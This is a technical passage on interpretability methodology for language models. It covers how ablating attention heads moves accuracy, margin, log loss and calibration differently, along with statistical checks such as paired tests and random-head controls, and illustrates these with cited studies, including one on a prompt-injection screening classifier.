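*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses a series of ablation and patching tests to check claims about what heads do. Removing a head can damage arithmetic even if the head doesn't perform arithmetic itself. Quirke reasoned that a head that carries an operation such as addition should be able to transfer it to another prompt. One of the most informative cases is L23H12, head 12 of layer 23 in the chat model Qwen2.5 7B.

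Quirke first zeroed heads one at a time at every token position and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell on several kinds of question. Zeroing L23H12 lowered it by 0.26 on arithmetic, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell by about 23%. The drop was 0.17 smaller on the next most affected kind of question. This gap was the largest for any head in the model, and the four heads ranked next had far smaller effects on arithmetic.

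Quirke also checked whether a simple classifier could tell from a head's output what kind of question the model was answering. For groups of five selected heads in this model, the classifier was right 77% to 91% of the time, but it did just as well with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Finding task information in a head's output is therefore weak evidence about that head's role.

The next test located the positions at which L23H12 matters. Quirke zeroed the head everywhere, then restored its original output either at the positions of the question or at those of the answer, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

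$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{damage from zeroing}-\text{damage remaining}}{\text{damage from zeroing}}$$

Restoring the head's output at the question positions undid 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions undid all of it. The head therefore has its effect while the model produces the answer. If the head had passed on the requested operation as the model read the question, restoring its output at the question positions should have undone more of the damage.

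For arithmetic, Quirke then copied the outputs of the five selected heads at the last four tokens of one prompt into a similar prompt that asks for another operation. The log probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 0.46, and the share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. When L23H12 was left out, the share stayed at 96.9%, so nearly all of the effect came from this head.

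A simpler explanation for this result is that the patch transferred the answer rather than the operation. Suppose the first prompt asks for 9 − 2, the second asks for 9 + 2, and the patch makes "7" more likely in the second. The head may have carried the instruction to subtract, or it may only have raised the probability of "7". Patching in the head's output from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation, such as 14 ÷ 2, can distinguish the two. If "7" gains as much as before, the head carries the answer. Quirke used controls of this kind elsewhere but reports none for this patch, and lists the transfer test for L23H12 as not applicable because the head acts on the answer side. The conclusion that L23H12 doesn't carry the operation therefore rests mainly on the restoration test.

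A control also changed the interpretation of a patching result for L0H0, another head in the same model. L0H0 matters for questions about clock times, and restoring it at the question positions repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing it. When Quirke moved its output from a question about adding hours to one about subtracting them, the log probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.21. In the control, where both questions asked for the same operation, the rise was 1.34. The patch had therefore moved general information about the prompt, not the instruction to add.

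Quirke is careful not to conclude too much from such negative results. To check that patching can transfer a task at all, Quirke inserted a vector known to represent a task into prompts that didn't specify what to do. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A failed transfer may therefore mean either that the head carries no operation or that the patch can't override the prompt's instruction.

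In the last tests, which examined the answers themselves, Quirke zeroed the five heads together. The right answer lost probability and plausible wrong answers gained it, so the ablation shifted the choice between answers rather than merely disrupting the text. Zeroing L23H12 alone spoiled 11 of 120 arithmetic answers, or 9.2%. (One appendix gives the same figure for all five heads.) But it also spoiled up to 10% of answers to control questions, mostly about times, so by this stricter measure the head isn't specific to arithmetic.

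Quirke describes L23H12 as an answer-side logit-bias head, meaning it raises the score of the right answer as the model writes it. Arithmetic questions have different right answers, so the head couldn't support them all with a fixed offset, like one that favours "A" or "No" on every question. Some of its effect could still be constant, such as a push towards numbers in general, but Quirke's screening and restoration tests all zeroed the head, which removed both the constant and the varying parts of its output. Mean ablation over arithmetic questions with different answers would show how much of the damage comes from the part that varies with the question.

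## Why accuracy and margin can disagree after a head is removed

Two experimenters can remove the same head in the same way and disagree about whether it is harmful if they use different measures. In the earlier example of a head with a fixed offset, zeroing the head doubled accuracy but halved the mean margin. Accuracy is the fraction of margins that are positive, while the mean margin is the average of their values. A few large decreases can therefore lower the mean even when many small increases turn negative margins positive and raise accuracy.

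### Counting margins and averaging them

Suppose a test has $n$ items with two options each, and removing a head changes the right answer's margin on item $i$ from $m_i$ to $m_i+d_i$. The two measures then change by

$$\Delta\text{mean margin}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i \qquad\qquad \Delta\text{accuracy}=\frac{N_{\text{up}}-N_{\text{down}}}{n}$$

Here $N_{\text{up}}$ is the number of items whose margin rises from below zero to above it, and $N_{\text{down}}$ is the number whose margin falls from above zero to below. Every $d_i$ counts in full towards the mean margin, but it affects accuracy only if it moves the item's margin across zero, and then it counts as one item regardless of its size.

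The table shows a test with five items on which the measures disagree.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Items 3, 4 and 5 | Accuracy | Mean margin | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head in place | 6 | 5 | −0.5 each | 40% | 1.9 | 0.586 |
| Head removed | 2 | 2 | 0.5 each | 100% | 1.1 | 0.335 |

Removing the head adds 1 to each of the last three margins, which corrects three answers. It also subtracts 4 from the first margin and 3 from the second, which changes no answer. The total falls by 4, so the mean margin falls by 0.8. The head is therefore harmful as measured by accuracy but helpful as measured by mean margin.

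Log loss agrees with accuracy here. The slope of its two-option formula shows how much a small change in the margin matters:

$$\frac{d}{dm}\ln(1+e^{-m})=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The fraction on the right is the probability of the wrong answer. At a margin of 6 that probability is 0.25%, so the loss hardly changes with the margin. At a margin of −0.5 it is 62%, so the loss changes much more. The first two items therefore add only 0.24 to the total loss, although their margins fall by a total of 7 logits. The other three items reduce the loss by 1.5 with a total margin increase of only 3 logits.

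Log loss can also agree with the mean margin and disagree with accuracy. Suppose the intact model has a margin of −6 on one item and 0.2 on each of the other four, and removing a head changes these to −1 and −0.2. Accuracy falls from 80% to zero. But the mean margin rises from −1.04 to −0.36, and the log loss falls from 1.68 to 0.90, because one very confident mistake has become a much less confident one. Someone who wants right answers should keep this head, but someone who acts on the model's probabilities, and for whom confident mistakes are especially harmful, may prefer to remove it.

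If removing the head raised every item's margin by the same amount, the mean margin would rise and accuracy could not fall. A disagreement between accuracy and mean margin is therefore a sign that the head raises the right answer's margin on some items and lowers it on others, or at least changes it by very different amounts.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports a case in which ablating heads greatly reduced the margin but barely changed accuracy. The open model OLMo 1B completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is right. The margin was the average logit of the right two-digit numbers minus the average logit of the wrong ones. Xu chose five heads that attend strongly to the starting year and replaced their outputs with averages. The margin fell by 1.98, from about 5.0, and accuracy fell by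 0.6 percentage points, from 99.6%.

The remaining margin of about 3 still kept a valid number as the top prediction in nearly every sentence. Xu concludes that accuracy is the wrong main measure for ablation in such models. That is fair for a test that the intact model nearly always passes, where accuracy, as Huang also notes, can hide changes in confidence that don't change the predicted word. On a test where many margins are close to zero, the same loss of two logits would have changed many answers.

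### A wrong answer outside the comparison

When there are more than two options, accuracy may depend on answers that the margin leaves out. Suppose the correct answer is "Mary" and the logits are 5.0 for "Mary", 1.0 for "John" and 5.4 for "the". The margin between the names is 4.0, but the model writes "the". If removing a head changes the three logits to 4.0, 1.0 and 3.5, the model now writes "Mary", even though the margin has fallen to 3.0.

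In Xu's experiments, OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion of them for each token, completed sentences like those about Mary and John. It scored the right name above the other name on 99.6% of prompts, with an average margin of 3.95, but scored it above all other words on only 58.6%. On most of the remaining prompts, a function word or punctuation mark outranked both names.

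Removing a group of heads that attend to the previous token raised this accuracy by 26 points. The choice between the two names can explain at most 0.4 points of the gain, because the right name already scored higher than the other one nearly every time. The rest must have come from cases where some other word had scored higher than the right name and no longer did after the removal. Measuring only how often the right name scored higher than the other name would have missed almost all of the improvement.

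Xu also removed five of OLMoE's heads that attend to the repeated name. The margin between the names fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, but accuracy rose by 0.6 points. Xu infers that one group of heads determines which word wins and another determines by how much. However, accuracy depends on whether the correct name outscores every other word, while the margin compares it only with the repeated name. The repeated name started far enough behind to gain three logits without overtaking the correct one, so the result doesn't require two separate groups of heads.

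In another task, accuracy and margin improved together. Xu gave Pythia 1B, an older open model, texts of the form "Tom lives in Paris. Anna lives in Rome. Anna lives in". The model scored the right city above the other city on 73.2% of prompts, but above all other words on only 49.0%. Replacing the outputs of five heads with their averages raised accuracy to 86.4% and the margin between the cities by 1.04. Removing five random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average. Removing any one of the five selected heads by itself raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

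After the removal, the right city had the highest score on 86.4% of prompts, so it must have outranked the other city on at least that many. At least 13 of the 37 points therefore came from a better choice between the cities. Up to 24 points could have come from unrelated words dropping out of first place, which would have little to do with recalling who lives where.

Four of these five heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Xu proposes that they add a signal from that token which competes with the real computation. Replacing a head's output with its average would preserve any signal that is the same on every prompt, so if Xu is right, the harmful part must vary between prompts.

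An experimenter can avoid the mismatch by measuring the margin against the best wrong answer on each item, since this margin is positive exactly when the model's answer is right. However, removing the head can change which wrong answer is best. The change in the margin then no longer comes from the same two logits, and direct logit attribution can't predict it because that method compares a fixed pair of words. Reporting both this margin and the margin against the named answer keeps the advantages of each.

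### A shift in the decision threshold

A classifier with two labels can make two kinds of error, and removing a head may reduce one while increasing the other. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that screens prompts for attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions. They tested it on 30,000 prompts, two-thirds of them harmless.

Researchers ranked the heads by a score that multiplies each head's direct push towards the label "attack" by its share of the residual stream. The score ignores the effect of normalisation. They removed the six heads that ranked highest on correctly detected attacks. The classifier then missed 257 more attacks overall but correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts, and accuracy fell by about 0.7 points.

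Bouger and colleagues suggest that some of these heads may reinforce competing signals, but a shift in the decision threshold is a simpler explanation. Let $s(x)$ be the logit of "attack" minus the logit of "harmless", so that the classifier reports an attack when $s(x)$ is positive. If a head adds a positive constant $b$ to $s(x)$ on every prompt, removing it has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0 to $b$. The classifier then flags fewer attacks and fewer harmless prompts, but its ability to distinguish between them doesn't change.

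Such a shift can move accuracy and the mean margin in opposite directions. If $b$ is 0.6, removing the head lowers the right answer's margin by 0.6 on every attack and raises it by 0.6 on every harmless prompt. There are two harmless prompts for each attack, so the mean margin rises by 0.2. The change in accuracy depends on how many attacks and harmless prompts have an $s(x)$ between 0 and 0.6. If 257 attacks and 50 harmless prompts fall in that range, the model gets 207 fewer answers right. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, the mean margin would stay the same even if many answers changed.

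The counts are consistent with a threshold shift but don't prove one. The head that dominated the rankings pushed towards "attack" on some prompts and towards "harmless" on others, so removing it doesn't just add a constant to $s(x)$. A direct test would use a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, usually AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a higher $s(x)$ than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Adding a constant to every $s(x)$ doesn't change AUROC. Bouger and colleagues report no such measure for the ablations.

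In a second ablation, removing the six heads that ranked highest on harmless prompts made the classifier lose 138 correct detections and 9 correct passes. A threshold shift can't increase both kinds of error, so these heads must have helped to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Accuracy fell by about 0.5 points, close to the fall in the first ablation, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference between the two ablations.

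### Rescaling of all logits

The rescaling that contributes to self-repair can also make accuracy and margin disagree. When the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, every measure that depends on the size of the margins changes, but the answers, and therefore accuracy, stay the same.

Suppose a model has a margin of 2 on three items and −2 on a fourth, and removing a head only multiplies all margins by 1.5. Accuracy stays at 75%. The mean margin rises from 1 to 1.5, which looks like an improvement, but the log loss also rises, from 0.63 to 0.80. The model was already overconfident, with 88% confidence in its answers and 75% accuracy, and the larger margins raise its confidence to 95%. Dividing all margins by about 1.8 would instead lower its confidence to 75% and the log loss to 0.56, even though the mean margin would fall to 0.55.

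The normalisation acts on each item separately, so the rescaling factor varies between items. If two items have margins of 4 and −3, and the factors are 1 and 1.5, the second margin becomes −4.5 and the mean changes sign, from 0.5 to −0.25, although neither answer changes. An experimenter can test for this effect by recomputing the logits with the divisor from the intact run. Any change in the margin that then disappears was due to rescaling.

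A model's confidence can change substantially while every answer stays the same. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) applied three existing methods that adjust a model's output probabilities to Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions of MMLU. Accuracy was 60.07% with all three, but the expected calibration error (ECE) differed. It was 0.057 with the simplest method, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, and 0.172 and 0.327 with the other two, which adapt the correction to each question.

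### Removing heads to improve calibration

Ren and colleagues wanted to improve calibration by removing heads instead of adjusting the output. Their method, CoCHI (class-oriented causal head intervention), aims at mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. It has four steps:

1. Sort the model's answers into four classes: right with high confidence, right with low confidence, wrong with high confidence and wrong with low confidence. High confidence means that the chosen option has a probability of at least 0.5.
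2. For each class, fit a gate for every head with the causal head gating method of Nam and colleagues, using the model's own answers as the target. In the class of confident mistakes, a head that gets a high gate is one that helps the model to make those mistakes.
3. Combine the heads that support confident mistakes with those that don't support confident right answers, and rank them by the larger of their two gate values.
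4. Set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on all questions. The number of heads, chosen by a search from 1 to 20, was ten for Llama and eight for each of two other models.

Ren and colleagues also tested simpler masks (sets of heads to zero out) on MMLU. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature scaling can't change an answer, so its accuracy is the same as the unmasked model's. Their tables don't list ECE for the unmasked model.

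| Heads set to zero | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | not given |
| Supporting confident mistakes | 20.4% | 0.475 |
| Not supporting confident right answers | 23.9% | 0.152 |
| "Interfering" with confident right answers | 42.7% | 0.069 |
| Both groups from step 3, without ranking | 21.9% | 0.385 |
| Random heads | 21.1% | 0.433 |
| Full method | 61.2% | 0.049 |

The fourth row shows that accuracy and calibration can change separately. That mask lowered accuracy by 17 points, yet the model's ECE of 0.069 is close to the 0.057 that temperature scaling achieved without changing any answers. The masked model was often wrong, but its confidence had fallen to about the level of its accuracy. The mask in the third row left accuracy near the level of guessing, but its ECE was still lower than that of either of the two adaptive methods at 60% accuracy.

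A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. If it gives each of four options a probability of 25%, it is right a quarter of the time and has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. AUROC can measure that separate ability by comparing confidence on right and wrong answers. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a persistent trade-off between calibration and this ability for estimates drawn from a model's hidden states.

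The five-item example shows a similar limit. With the two confident items in one group and the three doubtful items in another, removing the head lowers ECE from 0.375 to 0.274. However, average confidence goes from 77% to 73% while accuracy rises from 40% to 100%, so the model changes from overconfident to underconfident. The improvement in ECE comes entirely from the three corrected answers, because the model's lower confidence in the other two makes ECE slightly worse.

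The evidence that the full CoCHI method helps is weak. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so the result shows at most that accuracy did not fall much. The ECE was 0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the advantage over temperature scaling is about as large as the variation between runs. Temperature scaling also fits only one number and takes half a second. However, CoCHI had the lower ECE in all three models on each of MMLU, a medical exam and a science quiz, which would be unlikely if the small differences were only noise.

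Ren and colleagues also compared the masked and unmasked models within two classes of answers. ECE fell for right answers with low confidence, by 0.10 on MMLU, and by less for wrong answers with high confidence. When all the answers in a class are right, ECE is one minus the average confidence, and when all are wrong, it is the average confidence. The mask therefore seems to have raised low confidence and lowered high confidence, which a single rescaling can't do. But if Ren and colleagues sorted the questions by the unmasked model's answers, any disturbance would produce part of this effect. When something changes, confidence tends to rise on questions chosen because it was unusually low, and to fall on questions chosen because it was unusually high.

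The choice of heads is also open to doubt. Ren and colleagues fitted the gates on at most ten examples per class, or 40 per dataset, although Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Nam and colleagues used far more data, and the roles they found still changed from one fit to the next.

The random mask should show whether the choice of heads matters, but its result is hard to interpret. With this mask, the model's accuracy is 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that always writes the same letter could score this low if that letter is right less often than the others, so the mask may have destroyed the model's ability to answer. Ren and colleagues call the mask "size-matched" but do not state its size. Such a collapse would be surprising if the mask contained ten heads, because *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed 128 of a reasoning model's 1,920 heads without significantly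 changing its accuracy on mathematics problems. A much larger mask could explain the collapse, but it would not be a matched control for a mask of ten heads.

It is also unclear which heads count as interfering. Nam and colleagues define an interfering head as one with two low gates, and an irrelevant head as one with a high gate under pressure to keep heads and a low gate under pressure to drop them. Ren and colleagues repeat these definitions in their text, but their formal rule labels heads with one high and one low gate "interfering" and those with two low gates irrelevant. If they applied the rule as written, the "interfering" mask in the table removed heads that hardly matter individually. The 17-point loss could then mean that many such heads matter a great deal together.

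The ranking uses the larger of a head's two gate values, so a head with two low gates comes last. The full method would therefore seldom remove a head that is interfering in the original sense. The improvement in calibration probably doesn't come from removing heads that causal head gating identifies as harmful.

### Components behind accuracy and behind confidence

If some heads affected only confidence, an experimenter could remove them to improve calibration without losing correct answers. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) offers some evidence that a model's confidence can change without its answers changing. It describes a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved ECE without lowering accuracy. This result doesn't show that any head affects only confidence.

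In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same components produce a model's answers and its uncertainty. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on questions that mostly require factual recall. To measure uncertainty, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's last-layer activations to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. The training target for each question was the share of 32 sampled answers that were right, so if the model gets a question right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47.

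They then set the output of one attention layer or one MLP layer to zero at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the change in the probe's output. If the same components serve both purposes, a removal that lowers accuracy by 20 points should also move the probe's output by about 0.20:

$$m_{\text{intact}}-\hat m_{\text{ablated}}=\left|p_{\text{ablated}}-p_{\text{intact}}\right|$$

Here $m$ is accuracy, $\hat m$ is the predicted accuracy and $p$ is the average probe output. For the typical combination of model and dataset, the formula explained 33% of the variation in accuracy between removals. In 36 of 38 combinations, it did better than it did with the layers shuffled, at the 5% significance level.

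In a second experiment, the researchers erased the words that name a question's subject and then restored the model's internal state at one place at a time. In most cases, the recovery of the probe's output predicted more than 60% of the variation in how far the right answer's probability recovered. They conclude that a model's uncertainty mostly comes from the components that produce the answer, not from a separate mechanism that assesses the answer afterwards.

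For harmful heads, this suggests that removing a component will usually change both accuracy and confidence. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the other, so experimenters have to measure both. But the experiments removed whole layers, and individual heads within a layer could still have separate effects. The formula also ignores whether the probe's output rose or fell. Teplica and colleagues add that zeroing an early or late MLP sometimes destroys a model's ability to write coherent text. This would disturb both measures for reasons unrelated to either, and may account for part of the agreement.

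One exception resembles the copy suppression in GPT-2 small. For the question "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the model's state at the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, "Google", below its level with the subject erased. This pattern was common when the answer appeared in the question. The researchers suggest that the model may use something like the negative name movers to avoid copying words from the question. If so, these components lower the right answer's probability without removing the model's internal signs of knowing it.

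### What each measure can show

Accuracy and margin measure different things, so a claim that a head is harmful should be based on the one that matches the model's intended use.

| Measure | What it is fit to show | What can change without affecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model's first choice is right | Confidence, as long as no answer changes |
| Mean margin | The average push towards the right answer and away from a stated wrong one | The number of right answers |
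| Log loss | How much probability the right answer gets, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes | Accuracy, if other items make up for the difference |
| ECE | Whether stated confidence matches the frequency of right answers | Accuracy, if confidence changes with it |
| AUROC | Whether a score separates two kinds of item | The decision threshold and the scale of the scores |

Reporting two of these measures is better than reporting one. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports both accuracy and the average change in the difference between two answers' probabilities for each group of heads it removes. But two averages don't show why they disagree. If accuracy rises and the mean margin falls, the head may have been increasing the model's confidence on easy items, as in the five-item example, or pushing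 every item towards one label on an unbalanced test.

The full distribution of margins can distinguish these cases. In the five-item example, two large positive margins shrink and three small negative ones cross zero. A threshold shift would raise the margins of all items with one label and lower those of all items with the other, by about the same amount. Rescaling would move all margins away from zero, or all towards it, in proportion to their size. It is also useful to report the median alongside the mean, since a few extreme items hardly affect it. In the five-item example, the median rises from −0.5 to 0.5 while the mean falls.

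On a test with two options, a reader can also use the margins to calculate accuracy, the mean margin, log loss and ECE, and so check the claim with a different measure. With more options, the reader needs the logits of every option. Publishing the logits for each item takes little extra work, because the experimenter has to compute them anyway.

Results should include each item's margin before and after the head is removed. If one item's margin goes from 1 to −1 and another's goes from −1 to 1, the distribution of margins stays the same, and so do accuracy, the mean margin, log loss and expected calibration error. Only the paired margins show that removing the head corrected one answer and made another wrong.

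## How to tell a real improvement from a chance or faulty result

Removing a head can appear to improve a model even if the head does no harm. The program may have removed the wrong numbers, the head may have scored best of several hundred by chance, or removing almost any head might have had the same effect. Huang checked for these errors in GPT-2 small while looking for heads that a task needs, so a large effect in that study means that removing the head makes the model worse. The same checks apply to harmful heads, with the sign of the effect reversed.

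### Removing the right numbers

A program must zero a head's output before the output projection $W_O$ mixes the heads. Zeroing it afterwards is an easy mistake, because in GPT-2 small the product has as many numbers as the heads' joined outputs and can be cut into twelve blocks in the same way. A layer with two heads that output one number each shows what goes wrong:

$$W_O\,r=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

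The first head contributes (1, 3) to the product, so correctly removing it leaves (2, 1). Setting the first number of the product to zero instead gives (0, 4), which deletes part of the second head's contribution and keeps most of the first's.

Huang measured the consequences of this error with a copying task. The model reads four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads with the faulty method and with the correct one, and recorded how far the log probability of the right word fell. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five heads again did not overlap. The error is easy to miss because the faulty method still changes the model's output.

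The remedy is to intervene before the projection, while the heads' outputs are still separate. TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a guide to a software library for such experiments, does this by zeroing a head at a point called `hook_z`. Before each experiment, Huang's code also checks that the intervention zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that the output returns exactly to its original values afterward.

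In many newer models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so zeroing the shared values would disable all of those heads. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed single heads from such models by zeroing only each head's own query and output weights, and confirmed that the shared weights had not changed.

### A measure with room to move

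Accuracy could reveal little about whether removing a head helped on Huang's two tasks, because GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples and 0.0% of the addition problems right. On addition, removing a head could have made the right answers ten times as likely without making any of them the top choice.

Huang therefore used log probability to select and test heads. The log probability averaged −0.83 on copying, a typical probability of 44% for the right word. On addition it averaged −7.44, or about 0.06% for the complete answer. Since log probability and accuracy can disagree, an experimenter who cares about accuracy also needs a task of medium difficulty.

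A similar problem arises when an experimenter removes many heads at once. In Mishra's four models, accuracy on school mathematics stayed near normal and then fell sharply as more heads were removed. After that fall, comparing two ways of choosing heads would show only that both had ruined the model. Mishra decided in advance to compare them only if the series of removals included a point where accuracy was between 25% and 50% of the intact model's. The first series for the smaller models skipped this range, so Mishra repeated it in steps of one head.

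### Why the best of many heads looks better than it is

Suppose a model has 672 heads, as Llama 3.2 3B does, and removing any one of them has no true effect on accuracy. Each removal still changes whether the answer is right on 4% of 2,000 questions. That is 80 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the standard error of such a gain:

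$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.04-0}{2000}}\approx 0.0045$$

Here $q$ is the share of questions whose correctness changes, $\Delta$ is the true gain and $n$ is the number of questions. A typical head's measured gain is therefore within about 0.45 percentage points of zero. But the largest of 672 independent, normally distributed values is on average about 3.1 standard errors above the mean, so the best head will appear to gain about 1.4 points. It might correct 54 answers and spoil 26, which would look convincing to someone who did not know that 671 other heads had been tested.

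A gain of 1.4 points is similar to many of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues reported, although they measured theirs on separate test questions. Smaller sets of questions give larger misleading gains. Under the same assumptions, the apparent gain is 3.2 points for the 374 programming problems they used to choose heads for that task.

A change with no overall effect can still alter 4% of the answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found even more changes when they compressed language models. Accuracy usually stayed within two points, while at least 5% of answers often changed between right and wrong. Their explanation is that models tend to choose wrong answers by narrower margins. In Llama 2 70B, storing the weights with 4 bits each changed 5.0% of the right answers to exam questions and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The model had more right answers to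 begin with, and not every changed wrong answer became right, so the corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out.

The figure of 1.4 points is probably too high because it assumes that the errors in the heads' measured gains are independent. Every head is compared with the same intact model on the same questions, so if that model happened to do badly on them, removing almost any head would look beneficial. This shared error shifts all the gains together and doesn't make one head stand out from the others. If it accounted for half of the error variance, the best head's apparent gain would average about 1.0 points.

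Hu and Tang measured this inflation in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best score. The final score exceeded the system's accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These systems reused the same items over many rounds, so the figures don't apply directly to a single search among heads.

### New questions and a paired test

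Huang split the 200 copying examples in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured their effects on the other. Removing one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which reduces the word's typical probability by about a third. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

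Ranking the components twice in this way takes little compute and tests whether a search is finding anything. When Mishra did this for single MLP neurons, the rank correlation was only 0.059, so the choice of the best neuron would have been due to chance. The correlation rose to 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. A high correlation over all heads can still come mainly from a few very important ones, so it doesn't guarantee that the ranking of the harmful heads is reliable.

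Testing on new questions removes the inflation, because chance gains on the first set don't carry over, but ordinary sampling error remains. With 1,000 new questions and changes on 4% of them, the standard error is 0.63 points, and a removal with no true effect will appear to improve the score by more than that about one time in six.

A paired test takes this error into account by comparing the two models' answers to each question. Let $f$ be the number of wrong answers that the removal corrects and $b$ the number of right answers that it spoils. The gain in accuracy is $(f-b)/N$ for $N$ questions. If the removal has no true effect, each changed answer is like a fair coin toss, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is

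$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(f,b)}\binom{f+b}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{f+b}$$

The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose result changed, as explained in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) includes an example with 20 problems, of which a new method corrects eight and spoils one. The test gives $p = 0.039$.

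The same gain can be strong or weak evidence depending on how many answers changed. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes two comparisons on 10,000 items, each with a gain of 0.1 percentage points. In one, the better model corrects 11 of the other model's errors and introduces 1 new error ($p = 0.006$). In the other, it corrects 25 errors and introduces 15 ($p = 0.15$).

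Nguyen and colleagues report accuracies but not how many answers changed. The accuracies are still enough to judge their largest gain, SmolLM3's 131 questions on an arithmetic task. The model originally got 296 of 1,000 questions wrong, so the removal can have corrected at most 296 answers and spoiled 165, and even that split would be far too uneven to be due to chance. Qwen's 14-question gain on the same task is less certain, because $p$ would be 0.04 if the removal corrected 28 answers and spoiled 14, but 0.13 if it corrected 44 and spoiled 30.

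For translation scores, which don't divide answers into right and wrong, Michel and colleagues used a paired bootstrap. They drew 1,000 new samples of sentences from the test set, with replacement, and compared the intact and altered models on each sample.

Hu and Tang warn that McNemar's test is valid only for a single candidate, chosen in advance and tested on new questions. Trying several heads on the test questions and reporting the best one inflates the result again. If there are too few questions to set some aside, a statistical correction may help. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, developed one that gives valid margins of error for the best of many candidates, even if their errors are correlated.

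### Comparing with other heads

Removing selected heads can produce a real gain on new questions even if those heads are not special. For example, disabling random heads helped BERT. Any disturbance can help if a model's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones, and this gain would reappear on new questions. A matched control, which removes other heads in the same way, shows whether the choice of heads matters.

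Huang used two controls, each with 1,000 random sets of five heads. One drew from the entire model and the other matched the layers of the selected heads. Layer matching mattered because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where any damage affects all later layers. The average effect was 0.029 for sets drawn from the entire model and 0.051 for layer-matched sets, and no set reached the selected heads' 0.412. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the selected heads, the $p$-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, which is 0.001 here.

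Huang calculated the controls by averaging the effects of removing single heads, which required no further runs of the model. If an experimenter removes several heads together, each random set needs its own run, because the heads' joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The formula also shows how many random sets are necessary, because the smallest possible $p$-value depends on their number. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses three random sets for one measure and sixteen for another, so its smallest possible $p$-values are 0.25 and 0.06.

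A control can change a study's conclusion. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* tests whether removing heads helps a model name the object in a picture despite misleading text. On the easy and medium versions of a test with 3,166 questions, removing random heads from the same layers worked about as well as removing the selected ones, with results differing by at most five answers. The selected heads did better only on the hard version, by 28 answers. The paper therefore does not claim that its selection is better for this model. It used only one random set, so even the difference on the hard version is uncertain.

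Finally, Huang tested whether the selected heads matter especially for copying by subtracting their average effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, and 7.8% of random sets would do at least as well ($p = 0.078$). Huang had decided in advance to repeat the experiment once with 500 examples per task and report the result whatever it was. In the repeat, the difference fell to 0.056 and $p$ rose to 0.274, although the heads still had far larger effects on copying than either control. In DistilGPT2, the difference was clear ($p = 0.001$).

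These results don't prove that the heads in GPT-2 small serve both tasks equally. Huang tried only one other task, and a fall of 0.3 in log probability may not mean the same thing for an answer with a probability of 44% as for one with 0.06%. Huang also removed heads only by zeroing them, so the choice of replacement value could account for part of the effect. The experiment shows that these five heads matter more for copying than random heads do, but not what they compute.

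### Checks that separate the four explanations

Once a gain has passed these tests, further experiments can help explain it. The table lists the result to expect from removing the head under each explanation. A contrary result is evidence against that explanation.

| Check | Fixed bias | Restraining role | Task conflict | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary text | No firm prediction | Rises, and the model becomes more confident | Rises, mainly on text that resembles another task | No firm prediction |
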